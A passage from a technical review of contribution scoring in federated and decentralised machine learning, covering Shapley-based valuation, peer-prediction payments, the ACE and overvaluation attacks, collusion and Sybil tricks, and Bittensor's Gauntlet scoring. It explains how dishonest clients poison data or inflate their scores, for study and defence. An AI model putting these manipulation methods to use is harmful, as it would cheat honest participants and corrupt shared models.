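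Two of the requirements can also be relaxed. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that a balanced budget is possible if truthfulness only has to be the best choice on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others. Alternatively, a sponsor can cover the shortfall. Tu and colleagues use "budget balance" in this looser sense, to mean that total payments stay within a given budget. If a network pays its members entirely from their own fees, it has no sponsor, and the full conflict between the requirements remains.

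### Lying while the scores are computed

Participants can also manipulate the valuation. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers schemes that value blocks of data, such as one region's records, by retraining the model on different combinations of blocks. The server cannot see the data, so a client asked to train on one block can secretly use more data or poison the block.

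A client's total Shapley value is a weighted sum of the values of all coalitions. The weight is positive for coalitions in which the client supplies more than its overall share of the blocks, and negative for those in which it supplies less. A dishonest client therefore improves the results of coalitions with positive weights and spoils the results of those with negative weights.

For example, suppose client A has two of the three blocks, $a_1$ and $a_2$, client B has the third, $b$, and each block is worth 1. When the server requests $a_1$ alone, A trains on both of its blocks. When the server requests $a_1$ with $b$, A supplies only half of the requested blocks, so it poisons its part and leaves only B's contribution.

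| Coalition | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b$ | $a_1,a_2$ | $a_1,b$ | $a_2,b$ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Value after A's lies | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A's score rises from 2 to 8/3 and B's falls from 1 to 1/3. The scores still add up to 3, so checking the total would not reveal the change. The final model is unharmed because A used its real data in training.

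Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three clients and 11 or 12 data blocks, using rental listings, bank marketing records and health surveys. The attacker's Shapley value rose by 139, 106 and 210 per cent respectively. Its Banzhaf value rose by between 81 and 348 per cent, so the Banzhaf value's resistance to copying did not protect it against this attack. On the rental data, leave-one-out scores rose more than 500-fold, though they were close to zero without the attack. The distorted scores also led the server to choose worse data. When it retrained the rental model on the two highest-scoring blocks, accuracy was 83.5 per cent, compared with 89.9 per cent without the attack.

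Their remedy, Truth-Shapley, first computes each client's Shapley value using only complete datasets, then divides that value among the client's blocks with a second Shapley calculation. In the example, A's score depends only on the values of A's data alone, B's data alone and both together. Spoiling any result that includes A's data can only lower A's score, and A has no better data to add. The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in any of the three experiments.

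The guarantee assumes that every client believes its full, honest dataset gives the best model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes attackers who also want to damage the model. The number of retraining runs grows exponentially with the number of clients and blocks. The method also does not stop Sybil identities, because it still divides the full value equally among identical clients.

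A node that re-averages stored updates avoids this attack. Each neighbour sends one update, which the node uses in every coalition, so the neighbour cannot send a good version for some coalitions and a poisoned one for others. This weakens the case for basing payments on retraining.

### Participants that gain when others lose

Participants who split a fixed sum are competitors, because a lower score for one means a larger share for the rest. Some also compete outside the network. For example, two shops may train a recommendation system together while trying to win the same customers, and each benefits if the other's model is worse.

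Dorner and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023), analyse participants that can add noise or bias to what they share. Suppose ten nodes are estimating a common average, and each has one measurement with an error variance of 1. If they all share honestly, the average of their measurements has an error variance of 0.1. If one node adds noise with a variance of 100 to the number it shares, the average the others receive has an error variance of 1.1, which is worse than each would get from its own measurement alone. The cheating node knows what noise it added, so it can subtract it and keep the accurate average for itself.

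If the cheat gains anything from its rivals' errors, it always benefits from adding more noise. A charge can reverse this incentive. Suppose each node pays $C$ tokens times the squared distance between its report and the average of the other nine. Noise with variance $\alpha^2$ adds $C\alpha^2$ to the expected charge and $\alpha^2/100$ to each rival's error. If the cheat values one unit of rivals' error at one token, any $C$ above 0.01 makes the noise unprofitable.

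At $C=0.02$, an honest node pays about 0.02 tokens, a small price for a much better estimate. But a node whose true value lies 5 units from the others' pays about 0.52 tokens, over 20 times as much. The designer also has to know roughly how much a competitor gains from harming others. If the gain is 100 times as large, so is the necessary charge, and the honest node with unusual data pays about 26 tokens. The charge therefore works well when competitors have similar data, but poorly when the differences in their data are what make cooperation worthwhile.

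### Paying for agreement with peers

Measuring improvement requires validation data that everyone accepts. Peer prediction avoids this requirement by paying participants whose reports agree more often than chance would explain. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, published in May 2026, applies this idea to model training in a method called KFCA.

Each participant gives a report on many small tasks. In one version, it uses its trained model to label a shared set of examples, whose correct labels nobody needs to know. In the other, each model parameter is a task, and the report states whether the participant's update raises or lowers that parameter. The payment rule has four steps:

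1. Pair a participant $i$ with a randomly chosen peer $j$.
2. Choose some of the tasks as bonus tasks, and divide others into two separate penalty sets.
3. For each bonus task $k$, draw a task $p$ from the first penalty set and a different task $q$ from the second.
4. Pay 1 if the two reports on $k$ match, and subtract 1 if $i$'s report on $p$ matches $j$'s report on $q$. Average the results over all bonus tasks and peers.

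The subtraction removes the reward for agreeing by chance. Suppose two labels are equally common and honest models are right 90 per cent of the time. Two honest participants give matching labels with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ on the same task and 0.5 on different tasks, so each expects a reward of 0.32. A free-rider that always gives the same label matches its peer equally often in both cases and expects zero. A participant that reverses every label expects −0.32.

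The guarantee rests on what the paper calls the categorical-world condition. For any two labels $a$ and $b$, let $s_{ab}$ be the probability that the first participant's honest answer to a task is $a$ while the second's is $b$. Let $u_a$ be the overall probability that the first answers $a$, and $v_b$ the overall probability that the second answers $b$. The amount by which the pair of answers occurs more often than chance would explain is

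$$\Delta(a,b)=s_{ab}-u_a v_b$$

The condition requires $\Delta$ to be positive when the labels match and negative when they differ. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the rules by which the participants turn their answers into reports. The expected payment is then the sum of $\Delta(a,b)$ over all pairs of answers that lead to matching reports:

$$E(f_1,f_2)=\sum_{a,b}\Delta(a,b)\,\mathbf 1[f_1(a)=f_2(b)]$$

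Honest reporting includes every positive term and no negative one, so no other pair of rules can earn more. Another pair can earn as much only if both participants relabel everything in the same way, such as calling every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Correlated Agreement, which KFCA builds on, can give full payment to a participant that reverses its labels even when its peers are honest. It must also estimate correlations from everyone's reports before paying anyone, whereas KFCA needs only the pair's reports.

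An honest majority removes the incentive to relabel. With two equally common labels, an error rate of $\alpha$ and a share $\lambda$ of participants that reverse their labels, an honest participant expects

$$E=(1-2\lambda)\left[\tfrac12-2\alpha(1-\alpha)\right]$$

With an error rate of 10 per cent, an honest participant's expected payment is 0.128 when 30 per cent of participants reverse their labels, and zero when half do. If more than half do, expected payments are positive for those who reverse their labels and negative for honest participants.

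The theory also assumes that participants maximise their expected pay minus the cost of effort, that tasks are independent and alike, and that participants cannot tell bonus tasks from penalty tasks. Errors must also be independent of one another, conditional on the correct answer. These assumptions are plausible for a shuffled set of images but less so for model parameters, which depend on one another and keep the same positions from round to round.

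The largest experiments used KFCA to reward clients for fine-tuning language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Clients trained adapters (small sets of added parameters) for general language, finance, medicine or computer code, and KFCA compared the signs of their updates over ten rounds. Honest updates earned between about 0.21 and 0.45, while updates with reversed signs earned between about −0.37 and −0.46. Updates of zeros or random noise earned about nothing. A client that replaced a quarter of its signs with random ones earned roughly half the honest reward.

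Clients that resubmitted old updates earned less the older the updates were, but resubmitting a recent update still earned something. By the earlier condition, honest training pays only if it earns more than resubmitting a recent update, by a margin greater than the cost of training for a round. These tests also gave every client similar data in equal amounts, which makes agreement easier.

In a separate test, the MNIST digits were divided among five clients with varying degrees of heterogeneity. The categorical-world condition held for all pairs, but the honest reward fell to 0.039 at the most extreme setting. If two clients have no classes in common, each model gives nearly the same answer to everything, and both earn nothing. The paper regards this as unavoidable, since neither client can confirm the other's knowledge. This is a serious drawback for a network that needs rare data, because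 the only node with a rare class has no peer that can confirm its answers.

KFCA needs little computation, since the amount grows linearly with the number of clients if each has a fixed number of peers. On MNIST with ten clients, its rewards were closer on average to exact Shapley values than those of Correlated Agreement, and much faster to compute. It also ran in a circuit-board inspection system with five clients and 672 images, where it gave a low-quality client a smaller reward than the rest.

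Collusion is a greater danger than the 50 per cent limit suggests. The proof covers participants whose reports depend only on their own answers, but colluders can agree on a secret random sequence of reports and skip training altogether. Two colluders then match on every shared task and on half of the different ones, so each earns 0.5 from the pairing, compared with 0.32 for two honest participants. A colluder paired with an honest participant earns nothing on average, and neither does the honest one. If $r$ is the reward from a pairing of honest participants, colluders earn more than honest participants once their share exceeds

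$$\lambda=\frac{r}{r+0.5}$$

For $r=0.32$, this is 39 per cent. If training costs the equivalent of 0.1, it falls to 27 per cent, because colluders save that cost. At the reward of 0.039 measured under extreme heterogeneity, 7 per cent is enough even if training is free. Sybil identities make such a group easy to assemble, because KFCA pays each identity separately and one party can give all its identities the same sequence.

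Signs also contain no information about size. A participant could multiply an honest update by 100 and receive the full reward, so the network needs a separate limit on the length of updates.

The paper outlines a blockchain version that would work without a server. Participants first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their reports, so that nobody can copy another's answers or change their own later. A public source of randomness then selects the pairs, who reveal their reports, and a smart contract pays them. Participants may also have to lock up a deposit or register under a known identity, which would make Sybil identities harder to create. A prototype of the payment contract exists, but the design does not specify how to combine the updates without a trusted coordinator.

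### Attackers that need the system to keep running

Peer agreement and deposits both try to make attacks unprofitable. *Game of Coding* (2025) instead assumes that attackers will take part and uses their wish to be paid to limit the damage. It studies decentralised machine learning in which several nodes perform a computation and a data collector reconstructs the result from their answers. The nodes receive rewards only while the system is live, meaning that the collector can still recover a result. An attacker therefore wants the collector to accept its answer, preferably with a large error.

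In a simplified example, the correct answer is 0 and an honest node reports a number between −1 and 1. The collector accepts two reports if they differ by at most 3, and uses their midpoint. A saboteur could force a rejection by sending 1,000, but then nobody gets paid. An attacker that wants to be certain of payment without knowing the honest report must send a number between −2 and 2, which limits the error to 1.5. A stricter acceptance rule would reduce the error further, but the collector would reject more results.

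Conventional error-correcting codes require honest nodes to outnumber malicious ones by a certain margin, which an open network cannot guarantee. *Game of Coding* instead finds the best strategies for the collector and the attacker, and proves that the attacker's benefit at equilibrium does not increase when it controls more nodes, so it gains nothing by creating Sybil identities. Adding honest nodes does not always help the collector, and the paper provides an algorithm to detect and reduce this effect.

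The approach is better suited to computations with one correct answer than to local training, where honest updates differ because participants hold different data. It also works only if the attacker needs the reward. A competitor that would profit from the system's collapse can send a false value such as 1,000 and accept the loss of its pay.

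## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

Weighting or paying nodes by score makes sense only if a second training run would give similar scores and if harmful nodes score lower than useful ones. Experiments on federated learning with a central server cast doubt on both assumptions, even when nobody tries to manipulate the scores.

### How much scores vary without an attacker

*On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) reports more than 20,000 training runs in which every client was honest. The runs covered four image datasets, three or five clients, and eight aggregation rules, including plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The server computed Shapley values every round and converted the totals into shares of a reward.

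Changing the aggregation rule sometimes changed a client's share by half of the total reward. The largest differences occurred on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with three clients. Plain averaging agreed with the other rules more often than most rules did, but it still differed from them by up to 30 per cent of the total. Each client therefore has a reason to argue for the rule that gives it the largest share.

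Geimer and colleagues took each client's share of the data as its correct share of the reward. This is reasonable here because the clients' datasets differed in size but not in kind. They drew the sizes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing data at random, whose parameter $\alpha$ makes the division more even as it rises. If the server ignores the scores and pays all $n$ clients equally, the expected squared distance from the correct shares is

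$$\frac{n-1}{n^2\alpha+n}$$

For three clients, equal shares have a distance of 0.167 at $\alpha=1$, where dataset sizes vary widely, and 0.0022 at $\alpha=100$, where the sizes are nearly the same. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs with plain averaging, the Shapley shares had distances of 0.037 and 0.0077, which is much better than equal shares at $\alpha=1$ but worse at $\alpha=100$. Equal shares beat the Shapley shares at $\alpha=100$ under all eight rules.

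Krum gave by far the worst results. On the most uneven split of CIFAR-100, the largest error in any share averaged 51 percentage points, compared with 5 for plain averaging. Krum keeps only one update, so a coalition's value can jump when a new member changes which update Krum selects. In a coalition of two, Krum's formula has no neighbours to compare.

These errors may be larger in practice. Geimer and colleagues gave early rounds more weight and stopped counting contributions after a certain round. They chose that round separately for each rule by comparing the scores with the correct shares, which a real network would not have. The different stopping rounds may also explain some of the disagreement between rules.

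*FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, February 2026) proposed averaging out the noise in contribution shares. The server picks one of five aggregation rules at random in each round, repeats the whole training process 30 times and averages the resulting shares. The standard deviation between these runs was at most a quarter of that between runs that each used one of the eight ordinary rules. On the most even split of CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.057 to 0.005. The comparison favours the method because its five rules were the best performers in the earlier study and did not include Krum.

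The steadier shares were still often wrong. On that CIFAR-10 split, each of the three clients held about a third of the data, yet the worst share was off by an average of 27 percentage points. Equal shares would have been far more accurate. According to the abstract, FedRandom cut the distance from the correct shares by more than a third in half of all scenarios, but only 3 of the 36 published averages show a reduction that large, and the median reduction is about 11 per cent. Averaging cannot correct a score that is biased in every run, because it removes only random variation.

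Thirty training runs also need thirty times as much compute as one, and in a network under attack the attacker takes part in all of them. Drawing extra joining orders for the updates a node already has needs less compute. This reduces the sampling error but not the variation from training itself.

### Whether low scores identify attackers

A noisy score could still be useful if attackers scored far below everyone else. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, using five clients on CIFAR-10 and repeating every experiment ten times. All five clients had similar data, and one was an attacker that flipped either its labels or its gradients.

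The experiment compared GTG-Shapley, the truncated sampling method, with a score based on the cosine similarity between a client's update and the combined update. The server combined updates by plain averaging, Krum or Zeno. Zeno ranks updates by how much they reduce the loss on trusted data, minus a penalty for the update's length, and averages the highest-ranked ones. The table gives the scores under label flipping, rescaled to sum to one across the five clients.

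| Aggregation rule | Shapley, honest clients | Shapley, attacker | Cosine, honest clients | Cosine, attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.191–0.222 | 0.192 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Krum | 0.194–0.207 | 0.198 | 0.200–0.211 | 0.173 |
| Zeno | 0.186–0.209 | 0.210 | 0.206–0.208 | 0.172 |

With plain averaging, the attacker's Shapley score was higher than one honest client's. The scores also varied between runs by about ±0.04, four times the gap between the attacker and the honest average. If the variation is roughly normal and independent, the attacker scores below a randomly chosen honest client in about 57 per cent of runs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The cosine scores varied by only about 0.001, so a gap of 0.015 was enough to identify the attacker every time.

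Gradient flipping gave a similar result. With plain averaging, the attacker's Shapley score was 0.184, again varying by about 0.04. Its cosine score was 0.145, and the honest clients scored 0.214. Pejo and colleagues shifted the scores to remove negative values before rescaling them, so the published shares do not show whether a cut-off at zero would have caught the attacker.

Cosine similarity is better at flagging problems in these tests, but it measures contribution poorly. When one client held 51 per cent of the data, its cosine share was 0.556, largely because its own update made up half of the average it was compared with. A client that overstates its dataset size could raise its score in the same way. Shapley scores were nearly equal, at 0.187 for the client with 51 per cent of the data and 0.198 for the client with 6 per cent. Pejo and colleagues interpret this as measuring quality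 instead of quantity, but scores that were mostly noise would also be nearly equal.

In another experiment, the proportion of randomly reassigned labels rose in steps from none for the first client to all for the fifth. With plain averaging, the cosine scores fell as the label noise increased, from 0.215 to 0.173, but the Shapley scores followed no clear pattern. Under Krum, the cosine scores also failed to track the noise. The two clients with the most noise scored 0.219 and 0.212, while the client with correct labels scored 0.188, the lowest score. The cosine score measures similarity to the combined update, so when Krum selects a bad update, clients with similar updates score well.

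### Why robust aggregation can raise an attacker's score

Under Krum and Zeno, the label-flipping attacker's average Shapley score was slightly higher than under plain averaging. Pejo and colleagues attribute this to the Shapley value measuring each coalition after aggregation. If the aggregation rule removes a harmful update, adding that update to the coalition does no harm.

In the earlier three-update example, the malicious update had a Shapley value of −4.17. Suppose the node uses a robust rule that discards this update when all three are present, but cannot identify the bad update in a pair. The value of the full group rises from 5 to 8, so the malicious update's marginal contribution when it joins last rises from −3 to 0. Its Shapley value becomes −3.17 and its leave-one-out score becomes 0, the same as a free-rider's. With more neighbours, the rule can discard the update in more coalitions,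 which moves the Shapley value closer to zero.

That score correctly measures how much harm the update did after filtering, but it doesn't reliably show whether the sender deserves payment or trust. To identify attackers, a node should compute the scores with plain averages, even if it uses a robust rule to update its model.

The mechanism is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The increases from 0.192 to 0.198 under Krum and to 0.210 under Zeno are well within the variation between runs, and a statistical test found no significant change in the attacker's scores.

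### Why other experiments found clear separation

FedSV, by contrast, withstood attacks by half of its clients, and Otmani and colleagues found that its Shapley scores separated honest from malicious clients even in the early rounds. Much of the difference probably comes from the attack, in which malicious clients reversed the sign of every parameter, whereas a gradient-flipper reverses only the change from one round of training. If a round changes the parameter vector by 1 per cent of its length, reversing the parameters moves the model about 200 times as far as reversing the change. Any coalition that contains such an update performs very badly, so the attacker's marginal contributions are far more negative than noise would make them.

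The two results are therefore compatible. Shapley scores can expose an attacker that severely damages the model but may miss one that does mild damage, particularly when the other clients' updates compensate for it. SI-ChainFL fits this pattern, since its scores alone helped under heavy attack but not under light attack. Secure-CHG also fits, since against label-flippers its scores alone did worse than no defence, though its utility function uses no trusted data.

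### Manipulating the scores

All these attackers damage the model without trying to influence their scores. The ACE attack (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) instead raises the score of a client with poor data while leaving the model roughly as accurate as before. The client uses the models it received in earlier rounds to predict how the shared model will change, and submits an update that resembles the prediction rather than the result of its own training.

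Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which scoring method the server uses, but they found that ACE was still effective without this knowledge. The attacker does not need the server's validation data, the other clients' updates or even its own score. The main tests covered three image datasets and five scoring methods:

- a Shapley value based on validation loss;
- leave-one-out scores, also based on validation loss;
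- CFFL, which measures the validation accuracy of each client's model separately;
- GDR and RFFL, which both use cosine similarity to the combined update.

The attacker was normally the client that would have had the lowest score without an attack. When clients had different classes or amounts of data, ACE raised the attacker's score more than simpler tricks such as resubmitting the previous global update with added noise. ACE also worked against the Shapley and leave-one-out scores, although Pejo and colleagues describe it as an attack on a cosine score.

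The size of the gain depended on the scoring method. With ten clients and unequal amounts of CIFAR-10 data, the attacker's share of the total score rose from 0.045 to 0.196 under RFFL, moving the attacker from last place to first. Under CFFL, the share rose only from 0.086 to 0.106, but this was enough to reach second place. Across 18 combinations of method, data split and network size, with up to 50 clients, the attacker finished first in 14. ACE also took much less computation than real training, which needed between 7 and 271 times as much in tests with evenly divided data.

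Validation data offer limited protection because the predicted update combines what other clients have already learned and may therefore be good. CFFL cannot separate the sender's contribution to a model's accuracy from that of other clients. The Shapley value has the same weakness in principle, because its symmetry axiom requires equal scores for a predicted update and an honest one that have the same effect on every coalition.

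Pejo and colleagues designed two attacks that assume the attacker sees the other clients' updates before sending its own. In a server-based system, this might require collusion or eavesdropping. In the self-improvement attack, a client adjusts its update to get the highest possible score. In the targeted-decrease attack, it tries to lower a chosen rival's score while limiting the damage to the model.

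Self-improvement also required the whole validation set, and memory limits confined the tests to ADULT, a small dataset of census records. When the five clients had similar data, the attacker's GTG-Shapley score rose by 76 to 160 per cent in the individual rounds tested. With heterogeneous data, it rose by 54 to 68 per cent. Leave-one-out scores rose by 155 to 214 per cent in the third and fourth rounds, although the absolute changes were small.

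Targeted decrease needed only 1 to 3 per cent of the validation data. Pejo and colleagues tested it on ADULT and FashionMNIST. With heterogeneous data, the victim's score changed significantly in every case. When clients had similar data, most of the changes were significant on FashionMNIST but not on ADULT. A victim with unusual data is easier to single out because an update can lower its score without affecting everyone else's.

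The attacker always lost more score than the victim did. A client acting alone to maximise its pay would therefore have no reason to use the attack. But the remaining clients' GTG-Shapley scores often rose, so an attacker could sacrifice one identity to benefit another, or accept a loss to drive a competitor out.

Some of these assumptions are easier to satisfy without a server. Nodes receive their neighbours' updates directly, so a node that waits to send its own can see them first. A shared test set, such as the one TRIP-Shapley uses, gives the attacker the other information it needs. Nodes can prevent the waiting tactic by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of their updates before exchanging them. Private validation data would prevent self-improvement in the form tested. Neither measure stops ACE, which needs only past models.

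### Harm to the model and harm to fair pay

The ACE attack changed the final model's accuracy by between −1.4 and +3.8 percentage points compared with training without an attack. Accuracy often rose because the attacker's own data were poor, and a prediction based on all participants' work was a better update than one trained on those data. A defence that monitors only accuracy would therefore not detect the attack.

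In the RFFL test, accuracy barely changed, from 71.0 to 70.9 per cent, but the honest clients would still object if the scores determined their pay. If the server had divided 1,000 tokens among the clients according to their scores, the attacker's pay would have risen from 45 to 196 tokens, and the other nine clients would have lost about 16 per cent of theirs. Those with good data might then leave, which would eventually harm the model.

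Self-improvement is harder to judge. Pejo and colleagues argue that the attacker deserves its higher score because its update is better by the agreed measure. This is persuasive only if the improvement carries over to new data. A client that fits its update to the validation examples may raise the validation score more than it improves the model, so the network should check the result on a test set that no participant has seen.

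Targeted decrease harms both pay and the model. A single round of the attack can have little effect on the loss, but Pejo and colleagues found that repeated attacks made the loss diverge. They conclude that ordinary performance monitoring would be enough to detect the attack. Such monitoring would not necessarily identify the client responsible.

An inflated score can also prepare the way for later damage if it determines aggregation weights. For SI-ChainFL, Zhao and colleagues derive a convergence bound with an error term of order

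$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t C)^2$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the malicious participants' total weight in round $t$, $C$ is the maximum length of an update and $T$ is the number of rounds. The bound is useful only while the scores keep $\alpha_t$ small. If an attacker's weight rose from 0.045 to 0.196, as ACE's share of the score did under RFFL, and the attacker then sent harmful updates, this term could become about 19 times as large.

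### Attempts to stop manipulation

Xu and colleagues tried to detect ACE with five detectors: MultiKrum, FABA, Sniper, FoolsGold and one based on the trimmed mean. They made the task easier by telling the server how many malicious updates to expect. One of the ten clients was an attacker, so picking a client at random would catch it in 10 per cent of rounds. None of the detectors caught it in more than about 3 per cent of rounds, and FoolsGold never caught it.

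Most of these detectors look for updates that differ from the rest, but an ACE update is close to the average. FoolsGold looks for clients that resemble each other too closely, as several identities run by one party might, but a single ACE client does not stand out this way either. Pejo and colleagues tested no countermeasure against their two attacks.

The Everybody-Else score of 2026 was designed to resist clients that misreport scores. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that clients are otherwise honest in training and do not collude. An ACE client instead trains dishonestly and can report everything truthfully. Everybody-Else might still limit that client's gain, but only because it rewards all clients almost equally.

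*FEDRANDOM* suggests that changing the aggregation rule at random could make the rule harder for an attacker to identify. This might hinder attacks designed for a particular rule, but Geimer and colleagues did not test whether it does. It may not stop the ACE attack, which worked under several aggregation rules.

### A test protocol

Designers should test a scoring method in a simulated network with known attackers before relying on it. Each setting needs at least ten runs with different random seeds, and more if the scores vary as much as those in Pejo and colleagues' experiments. The final test data must be separate from the data used for scoring.

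Three results matter most: the accuracy of the honest nodes' models, the share of weight and pay that attackers receive, and the probability that an attacker scores below an honest neighbour in the same run. The last should be close to 100 per cent. At 50 per cent, the scores contain no information about who is malicious. The tests should cover the following:

1. Attackers that know the scoring rule. At least one should try to raise its score without training, one should try to lower a rival's, and one should behave well until it has earned trust. FedSV's published results cover only sign reversal. Che and colleagues include manipulation of the scores in their threat model, but their main experiments measure attacks on the model.

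2. The attacker share in each neighbourhood. Suppose 6 of 20 nodes are malicious and each node has five randomly chosen neighbours. On average, about two of the 14 honest nodes will have a malicious majority around them. The results for these nodes should appear separately, because a network-wide average can hide their failure. Studies with a server, including FedSV, Secure-CHG, ACE and the work of Pejo and colleagues, cannot test this.

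3. Heterogeneous data. The network should include an honest node that is the only one with a certain class, as well as a free-rider, to check that the scores can tell them apart. Pejo and colleagues omitted heterogeneous data from their label-flipping and gradient-flipping tests, so their clear cosine result may not hold when honest updates also point in unusual directions.

4. Several network shapes, such as a ring, a random network and clusters joined by a few links. The server-based studies omit this too. TRIP-Shapley's experiments covered several shapes, but its threat model excludes poisoned models.

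5. Honest nodes wrongly excluded. The designer should report the rate for each node as well as the average, since an average of 5 per cent could mean that one node in 20 is excluded in every round. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) compared six robust methods on three image datasets and several network shapes. All six treated groups less equally than weighted averaging did, even without an attack, because they mistook minority nodes' updates for malicious ones. Otmani and colleagues report accuracy and loss for FedSV but not how often it excluded honest clients.

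6. Accuracy without an attack. A defence runs in every round, so even a small loss of accuracy may cost more than a rare attack. FedSV's experiments always included at least four malicious clients out of 20. They compare its accuracy with that of plain averaging in an honest network, but omit FedSV's own accuracy there.

7. Computing cost. This means model tests, messages and seconds per round, measured on the slowest device that will take part. Otmani and colleagues give no running times and leave larger numbers of clients to future work.

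8. A cheap baseline without game theory. BALANCE's distance check is a good choice, as is the cosine similarity between a neighbour's update and the gradient on the node's own validation data. FedSV and Secure-CHG were compared only with server-based defences. If Shapley scores do no better than these simpler checks at limiting damage or dividing pay, the extra computation is wasted.

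## Paid open training of large language models

Since 2025, anonymous participants have trained language models together over the internet on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019, and Fortune (2025) put TAO's total market value at $2.7 billion in December 2025. Participants earn TAO according to their contribution scores, which gives them a motive to cheat that participants in simulations lack.

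Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and scoring rule. On subnet 3, a team now called Covenant AI set the task of training a language model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the subnet's scoring system, Gauntlet.

### Open entry and assigned data

Anyone with suitable hardware may join without approval or identification. One party can therefore register several identities, and nobody can guarantee that malicious participants stay below a given share.

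The data are easier to handle than in a network of hospitals. They are public text, so there is no private data to protect. In every round, each participant gets its own portion of the same collection, so honest contributions should resemble one another, and no participant holds a rare class that the others lack. A contribution mostly reflects how much computing a participant does and how well.

All participants also keep identical copies of one model. In an earlier version of the system, the copies could drift apart, and Lidin and colleagues found it hard to tell whether score differences came from the contributions or from the drift. Networks in which every node has its own model have the same problem.

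Each participant sends a pseudo-gradient, the difference between the model before and after local training:

$$\Delta_i=\theta^t-\theta_i^{t+1/2}$$

A pseudo-gradient is an update with its sign reversed, so the other participants subtract it. For a model with 72 billion parameters it would take up about 290 gigabytes, too much to send over an ordinary connection every round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger of the team's two published runs. Participants in that run divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change took 2 bits and its position 12, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants saved what they had left out and added 95 per cent of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient.

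### From upload to payment

Validators score participants' work, and in each round a validator first runs fast checks on many participants. Each participant must upload its pseudo-gradient in the right format within a short time window, and must report two values from every parameter tensor (array of parameters) in its model. The validator averages the absolute differences between these values and its own, then divides by the learning rate. In the first run, each round moved a parameter up or down by the learning rate, so the result is roughly the number of rounds the participant has fallen behind. A result above 3 counts as a failure. The validator multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75 for each failed evaluation.

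The validator then picks a few participants at random, five per round in the first run, and applies each one's pseudo-gradient to the model by itself:

$$s_i(D)=F(\theta,D)-F(\theta-\beta\Delta_i,D)$$

Here $F$ is the loss, $D$ is a sample of text, and $\beta$ is a step size, set below the learning rate because smaller steps give steadier rankings. BANT's score has the same form. Lidin and colleagues expect badly scaled contributions to score poorly, but their published algorithm keeps only the sign of each pseudo-gradient entry when computing the score, so multiplying a whole pseudo-gradient by 1,000 leaves its score unchanged.

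Everyone can see the uploaded pseudo-gradients, so a participant could copy another's and submit it before the window closes. To catch copying, the validator compares the score on the participant's assigned text $D_i$ with the score on random text, and keeps a running average of the results:

$$m_i\leftarrow\gamma m_i+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl[s_i(D_i)-s_i(D_{\text{rand}})\bigr]$$

Honest training usually lowers the loss more on the assigned text. If it does so in 80 per cent of tests, $m_i$ approaches 0.6. A copied pseudo-gradient comes from training on someone else's text, so it lowers the loss more on the copier's assigned text in only about half of tests, and $m_i$ stays near zero.

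The check shows that somebody trained on the assigned text, but not that each identity did separate work. A party with ten identities could train once on all ten portions and upload the result ten times with slight alterations. Each copy would tend to pass, although less reliably, and would benefit from ten times the usual data. Neither paper tests this attack.

Loss scores also vary greatly from round to round, even for a participant that changes nothing. Gauntlet therefore converts them into ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. It treats the participants tested in a round as players in one match, ranks them by their loss scores on random text, and adjusts their ratings accordingly. In a simulation with three participants, the ratings soon distinguished between one that trained on twice the usual data, an ordinary one, and one that was three rounds behind. But the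 ratings depend only on rank, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. They also change gradually, so a participant that turns malicious can keep some of its old rating.

A participant's final score is $P_i=m_iR_i$, where $R_i$ is its rating. In the first run, the 15 highest scorers each got an aggregation weight of 1/15 and the others got zero. The validator published the list, and every participant downloaded those pseudo-gradients and averaged them itself. Participants outside the top 15 could still earn money, because payment follows a different formula:

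$$x_i=\frac{(P_i-P_{\min})^2}{\sum_k(P_k-P_{\min})^2}$$

The square is meant to discourage participants from splitting their hardware among several identities. Suppose one participant scores $S$ above the minimum, while $k$ identities sharing the same hardware would each score $s$ above it. Splitting loses money only if $S>\sqrt{k}\,s$. With ten identities, $S$ must be more than about 3.2 times $s$. Ten times the computing power does not guarantee that, because ratings come from rankings.

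Subtracting the minimum score creates another weakness. Suppose two honest participants score 20 and 10 and a copier scores 0. They receive 80, 20 and 0 per cent of the pay. If a fourth participant scores −10, the shares of the first three become 64, 29 and 7 per cent. A party could therefore register an identity that does badly on purpose to raise the pay of its other identities. Setting negative scores to zero instead of subtracting the minimum would prevent this.

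### One contribution tested alone

Gauntlet's loss score measures the marginal contribution a participant makes on joining an empty coalition, whereas the Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions. The difference matters when contributions overlap, as in the earlier example, where nodes A and B held nearly the same records. Either node alone was worth 5, as were both together, while C's rare examples always added 3.

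| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested alone, as in Gauntlet | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

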